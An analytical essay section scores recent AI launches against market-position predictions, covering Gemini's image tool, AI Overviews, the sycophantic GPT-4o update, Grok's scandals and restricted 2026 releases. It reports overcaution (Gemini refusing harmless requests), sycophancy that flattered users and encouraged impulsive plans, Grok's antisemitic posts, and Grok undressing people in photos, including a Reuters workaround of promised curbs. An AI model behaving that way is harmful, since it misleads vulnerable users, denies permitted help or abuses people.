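Finally, a company's position in the market for a product should affect its caution more than its overall size does. In Arrow's calculation, only the profit that the new product would displace holds an incumbent back, however much the company earns elsewhere. The most informative test would compare one company's launches in a market it leads with its launches in a market where it trails, because its size, lawyers and stated principles are the same in both. The prediction would be wrong if the company were equally careful in both markets, or if size predicted caution better than position did across many companies. That could happen if scandals in minor products often drove away customers of a company's main business.

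## Later launches that test the pattern

Five launches since mid-2023 can help test whether companies with less to lose launch products with worse known faults, whether market leaders become less cautious once a rival launches, and whether market position matters more than size. In each case, the product failed in public and its maker had to respond.

OpenAI led the chatbot market throughout. Search Engine Roundtable (2024) linked to an estimate by Similarweb, a web analytics firm, that ChatGPT was on track for 2 billion visits in May 2024. By late 2025, ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users. Google was therefore a challenger in chatbots when it added an image generator to Gemini in February 2024, but it was the incumbent in search, with about 91% of the world market, when it added AI-written answers to its search engine that May. xAI, which Elon Musk founded in 2023, was a much smaller challenger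 in chatbots. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, cites an estimate that xAI's chatbot, Grok, had 83.5 million monthly users at the end of 2025.

### Google's image generator and AI Overviews

Google launched Gemini's image generator at the start of February 2024 and stopped it from generating pictures of people three weeks later. In *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, Raghavan (2024) explained that Google had tuned the tool to avoid the faults of earlier ones, such as violent or sexually explicit images, and to show a range of people, so that a request for football players would not always produce the same ethnicity. But Google had not accounted for requests where a range was clearly wrong, such as those about a particular historical setting. The model also became much more cautious than Google had intended and refused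 harmless requests.

Critics including Musk called Google "woke" over its images of historical figures, and Google paused the feature on 22 February, according to *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch as complaints surge* (Morris, 2024). Google began restoring images of people only in late August, at first for paying users. The fault came partly from an attempt to prevent a different embarrassment. Raghavan mentioned no warning from testers, so the episode is weak evidence of how much known risk Google would accept.

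Raghavan also wrote that Gemini might be unreliable about current events and recommended using Google Search instead, "where separate systems surface fresh, high-quality information". Within three months, Google was putting a language model's answers at the top of its search results.

Google had prepared for this launch more carefully. It had tested the answers, called AI Overviews, in a year-long public trial, and 9to5Google (2024) noticed that they had become less common since the trial began. Figures in Search Engine Roundtable's launch coverage suggest that, shortly before the launch, 14% of queries produced an AI answer automatically, 28% produced one only if the user pressed a button, and 58% produced none. Google then opened the feature to everyone in the United States. It expected to reach hundreds of millions of people within a week and more than a billion by the end of the year,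 according to Search Engine Land's *Google rolls out AI Overviews in US with more countries coming soon*.

Users soon shared answers that recommended eating rocks and using glue to make cheese stick to pizza. About two weeks after the launch, Google's post *AI Overviews* attributed the answers to gaps in the information available on the web. Practically nobody had asked how many rocks to eat, and one of the few pages on the subject was satire that a geological software company had republished. The glue came from a discussion forum. LaMDA had made up its moon rocks, whereas AI Overviews drew on a real source but presented a joke as serious advice.

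Before launching AI Overviews, Google red-teamed the feature, tried it on typical queries and tested it on a portion of real searches. After the launch, it kept the feature running and made more than a dozen changes, including better detection of nonsensical questions, less use of satire and forum posts, and tighter limits on health topics. Google said the answers were about as accurate as its featured snippets, the short extracts from web pages that it already showed above the results, but it gave no accuracy rate. It also said it had found content policy violations on fewer than one in 7 million unique queries. That figure covers harmful or obscene answers, so it leaves out answers that are merely false.

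In 2022 Google had treated factual errors as a reason to wait, but by May 2024 it was willing to accept some in search. This change closely fits the pattern of a leader accepting more risk after its rivals launch, though better technology may account for much of it. LaMDA had often made unsupported claims, whereas Google designed AI Overviews to show only information that top search results backed up.

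The two launches also allow a comparison between Google in search, where it led, and in chatbots, where it trailed. Google seems to have been more careful in search before launch, as one would expect if market position matters. After the failures, however, it was more cautious with the chatbot, switching off its images of people but leaving the search answers on. One practical reason was that Google could stop AI Overviews from appearing for whole classes of query. Another was that a silly answer about rocks caused less political trouble than pictures that seemed to reflect a position on race. Still, if Google had simply been protecting its most valuable product, it would have been at least as quick to withdraw the search answers.

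### The GPT-4o update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model that ChatGPT used by default. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update made the chatbot noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users and also encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive plans.

OpenAI's engineers had made many versions of the update and picked the few that scored best for intelligence and safety. They then ran an A/B test, in which some users get a new version and the company compares their behavior with that of everyone else. A version known internally as HH won. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users preferred its replies and were more likely to come back daily (*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, The New York Times, 2025). OpenAI released HH even though the team responsible for ChatGPT's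 tone thought it was off. The team found it too eager to keep the conversation going and too extravagant in its praise of users.

The accounts differ on how specific the warning was. OpenAI wrote that its testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, although some said the model "felt" slightly off. Three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. If they are right, OpenAI knew what the problem was. Either way, its launch process included no test for sycophancy, even though its guidelines discouraged the behavior and Anthropic had developed such a test in 2022.

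The update had added a reward to the model's training based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI thought this had weakened the main reward, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. People tend to approve of replies that agree with them, and the A/B test could not catch the fault because it also relied on what users liked. Microsoft's 71% approval figure for Bing had a similar weakness. Georgetown Law's *AI Sycophancy & OpenAI* also records explanations from staff that the update had launched with hidden instructions that had unintended effects, and that OpenAI "didn't bake in enough nuance" when using the feedback.

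Users began mocking the new version at once. OpenAI changed the model's hidden instructions late on Sunday 27 April and the next day began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours. This corrected the most obvious sycophancy in about four days. But the earlier version, from March, was sycophantic too, as Altman more or less admitted when he wrote that "the last couple of" updates had been. OpenAI kept it because it did not want to lose its gains in math, science and coding. OpenAI took more than three months to correct this milder sycophancy, making the less flattering GPT-5 the default model in August.

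The harm may have been serious. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died. HH was the default for only a few days, so it cannot account for most of these cases. Their article also does not establish how many would have happened with a less flattering chatbot.

This case counts against the idea that companies with less to lose take more risk, because OpenAI overrode its own testers even though it had the most popular chatbot in the world. It is also weaker evidence against the idea that market position matters more than size. OpenAI led its market but was much smaller than Google or Microsoft, and it behaved more as LeCun expected a startup to. The most likely reason is that flattery increased use of the product, so OpenAI stood to gain from the misbehavior until people noticed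 it.

There is no sign that a rival's launch prompted the decision in April. There was more evidence of competitive pressure by October, when Nick Turley, who ran ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" and told employees that OpenAI faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen". He said the safer version of the chatbot was not connecting with users, and linked to a memo with a goal of raising daily users by 5% before the end of the year. OpenAI had already seen in April what could happen when it put usage first, though setting a usage target is not the same as deciding to accept a fault.

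### Grok in July 2025

xAI had wanted Grok to be edgier than other chatbots. On 8 July 2025, a few days after Musk said an update would significantly improve its answers, Grok posted antisemitic replies on X, Musk's social network, and called itself "MechaHitler", according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*. xAI blamed lines in Grok's hidden instructions, which Willison (2025) quoted. One told the model that it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". The others told it to match the tone of the post it was answering and to keep its reply engaging.

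Microsoft had also instructed Sydney to be engaging, according to its leaked rules, and Sydney had also copied the tone of its conversations. Anyone at xAI who had followed the Bing launch had reason to expect that a model with such instructions would answer extremists in their own tone.

*Grok's Meltdown* (Ticong, 2025) reports that the abuse went on for 16 hours. xAI apologized that Friday and said it had removed the code responsible. The technology site Maginative reported that by then the European Commission had received a complaint about Grok's remarks on Polish politicians, and Turkey had blocked some of Grok's content. xAI clearly accepted a risk of offending people, since it had written that into Grok's instructions. But no public evidence shows that anyone had warned xAI that Grok might praise Hitler, so the case only weakly supports the prediction about companies with less to lose.

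### Grok's images of real people

The warnings before Grok's next scandal were much clearer. In the Washington Post investigation *Elon Musk’s xAI mission tried to boost users*, Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin reported that X's safety teams had repeatedly told managers that its AI tools could let people make sexual images of children or celebrities. X mostly found child abuse images by comparing them with a database of known ones, which could miss a newly altered photograph. As early as June 2025, a post about Grok undressing women in pictures drew more than 27 million views. For most of that year, xAI's own safety team had two or three people, while OpenAI and other rivals had dozens.

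At a meeting shortly before the scandal, Musk "was really unhappy" about restrictions on Grok's image generator, a source told Gold for CNN's *Elon Musk’s xAI under fire for failing to rein in ‘digital undressing’*. Around the same time, three people who had worked on safety at xAI announced they were leaving. In December, the company built its editing tools into X and let anyone with an account use them.

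By the end of the month, users were publicly asking Grok to undress women in other people's photographs, and it complied. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit, estimated that Grok made 3 million sexualized images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. On 2 January, Bloomberg Law's *Grok Makes Sexual Images of Kids as Users Test AI Guardrails* (2026) noted that such images broke xAI's rules.

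xAI corrected the problem slowly and in stages. An employee wrote on 1 January that the team was looking into tighter safeguards, and two days later Musk warned users that they would face consequences for making illegal content. On 9 January the company limited image generation on X to paying subscribers, but left it free in the separate Grok app, according to Bloomberg Government's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026). Five days later X said it had stopped the Grok account from editing pictures of real people into revealing clothes. It also blocked users from generating new ones on X in places where they were illegal, the German broadcaster DW reported. Even then, Siddiqui and colleagues found that people in the United States could still make them in the app. In early February, Reuters got Grok to produce sexualized images of people after telling it that they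 had not consented, according to Gairola (2026), in *Elon Musk's Grok Still Generates Nonconsensual Sexualized Images Despite X's Promised Curbs*.

Available safeguards could have prevented much of this. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told Gold that a company could scan images for children and make the model more careful when it found one. But he added that this would slow replies, use more computing power and sometimes block harmless requests. xAI was trying to win users, and it gained some during the scandal. Grok rose to the top ten in Apple's ranking of free apps, from dozens of places below ChatGPT, and its average daily downloads were 72% higher from 1 to 19 January than in the same part of December.

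The possible penalties were large but distant. Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom (2026), opened an investigation of X on 12 January and can impose fines of up to 10% of a company's worldwide revenue. On 14 October, Ofcom narrowed the case to illegal content and to complaints and reporting, according to Digital Policy Alert. French authorities searched X's Paris offices in February (Branch, 2026, *The Trump Administration's Grok Dilemma*). The European Commission opened its own case in January and had not decided it by 3 December. Vergnolle found that X had left Grok out of all three annual risk reports required by European law, and that one of them rated the spread of child abuse material a "low risk item".

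xAI's launch supports the "less to lose" prediction more strongly than any other. xAI, a challenger, had specific warnings of a serious fault, released the product to everyone and took weeks to correct the fault only partly. Musk's opinions could also explain this, since he had long objected to what he considers censorship and might have removed the same safeguards if he had run a market leader. Because xAI was both behind in chatbots and much smaller than Google, the case also can't separate the effect of market position from that of size.

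### Policies that depend on what rivals do

Two leading developers have said in writing that a competitor's conduct could change their own. In April 2025, ten days before it finished releasing the sycophantic update, OpenAI published a new version of its *Preparedness Framework*, the policy it uses to judge whether a model could help cause severe harm, such as through biological weapons or cyberattacks. OpenAI said it might adjust its own requirements if another company released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to confirm first that the danger had changed, to announce the adjustment publicly, and to keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. The policy did not cover flattery, so it had no bearing on the GPT-4o decision.

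The argument for such a clause is that strict safeguards at one company achieve little if anyone can get the same dangerous help from another. But the clause can also let the least careful company set the standard, since every other company can cite that company to justify weaker safeguards. OpenAI's conditions make that harder, and if OpenAI keeps its promise, outsiders will know when it has relaxed its rules because of a rival.

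Anthropic went further in February 2026, when it dropped a promise it had made in 2023. It had said it would pause the training of more powerful models if it could not make them safe enough by its own standards, whatever other companies did. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told TIME that such promises made little sense if competitors were racing ahead. TIME reported that under the new policy, Anthropic would consider a delay if it believed both that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. This resembles the equilibrium in Fudenberg and Koh's model, where only the company in front needs to stop.

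In 2022, Anthropic held Claude back even though it could not know whether anyone else would wait. The change of policy is therefore good evidence that competition can weaken a company's promises. It is weaker evidence about launches, because a company can drop a promise and still act carefully.

### Limited releases in 2026

Anthropic was careful in practice only weeks later, in April 2026. It gave Claude Mythos Preview, a model that was unusually good at finding and exploiting unknown software flaws, to a selected group of organizations and said it had no plans to make that version generally available. Anthropic wanted them to repair important software before attackers had similar tools. The danger was different from Sydney's or Grok's because Mythos could do the most damage when it did exactly what its user asked.

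Limited releases can also save money or computing power. Anthropic charged participants $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens for Mythos, so the model was probably expensive to run. But a company worried only about cost could have sold access to anyone at that price. Anthropic instead offered participants up to $100 million of free use and chose them largely for the software they maintained. A shortage of computing power is harder to rule out. Anthropic might have struggled to serve millions of people even at that price, and a small program for security work would have addressed both the shortage and the risk of a wide release.

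Google announced its own leading model, Gemini 4 Carbon, on 28 October and at first gave access only to selected cybersecurity defenders. Franzen (2026), in *Google unveils Gemini 4 Carbon, retaking the world's no. 1 spot*, reported that Google wanted to gather feedback and improve the model's guardrails before a wider release. On 10 November, Google opened the model to developers, businesses, scientists and consumers (Kavukcuoglu, 2026, *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available*).

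That was 13 days after the announcement. Google had also left 13 days between giving defenders early access to its previous model, Argon, on 30 September and releasing it more widely on 13 October. The identical gaps suggest a planned head start for defenders more than a wait until the guardrails passed some test. A head start can still make people safer, but only if defenders can find and fix enough flaws in under two weeks.

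Cost does little to explain why Google restricted Carbon. Its introductory prices were the same as Argon's, $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, although Google could have been selling either model at a loss. Computing supply may have mattered more, since Google said its own teams had seen Carbon run for days at a time, and a short delay would have given it time to prepare for demand. Google has not published figures that would settle this, but its choice of security specialists as the first users best fits the safety explanation, as Anthropic's choice did.

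Google accepted the delay even though its rivals were close behind. Carbon scored 59 points on an index by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, while its nearest rivals from Anthropic and OpenAI scored 58 and 57. If leaders always became less cautious when rivals were close, Google would have released Carbon to everyone at once. But companies no longer seem to delay a release because a model invents facts. Franzen noted that Carbon hallucinated more often than Argon on a test of factual knowledge, and Google did not mention this as a reason to limit access.

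### How the cases score

In the table, "weakly" means another explanation fits about as well. Mythos counts only weakly against the first prediction because Anthropic had shown similar restraint in 2022, when it had much less to lose.

| Case | Position at the time | Companies with less to lose accept more known risk | Leaders relax after a rival launches | Position matters more than size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
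| Gemini images, February 2024 | Challenger in chatbots | Unclear | Not tested | Mixed |
| AI Overviews, May 2024 | Incumbent in search | Unclear | Weakly for | Mixed |
| GPT-4o update, April 2025 | Incumbent in chatbots | Against | Unclear | Weakly against |
| Grok's antisemitic posts, July 2025 | Challenger in chatbots | Weakly for | Not tested | Unclear |
| Grok's images of real people, January 2026 | Challenger in chatbots | For | Not tested | Unclear |
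| OpenAI's clause on rivals, April 2025 | Incumbent in chatbots | Not tested | Weakly for | Not tested |
| Anthropic's pause commitment, February 2026 | Among the leading developers | Not tested | Weakly for | Not tested |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Among the leading developers | Weakly against | Not tested | Unclear |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, October 2026 | Narrow lead in model quality | Unclear | Weakly against | Unclear |

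The evidence behind these scores is uneven. Employees of OpenAI and xAI told reporters about internal warnings at their companies, but most of what is known about Google's two launches in 2024 comes from Google itself. Google's staff may have raised doubts that never became public.

A bigger problem is that companies rarely announce that they have delayed a product. Outsiders know about LaMDA's long wait because people talked to The Wall Street Journal, and about Claude's because Anthropic chose to mention it. In an invented example, challengers and incumbents each receive serious warnings before ten planned launches. The challengers go ahead with eight and the incumbents with two, and half of each group's launches end in a public scandal. Outsiders would then see four scandals at challengers and one at an incumbent, all following ignored warnings. The incumbents would look just as reckless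 as the challengers, although they had heeded the warnings for eight of their ten launches.
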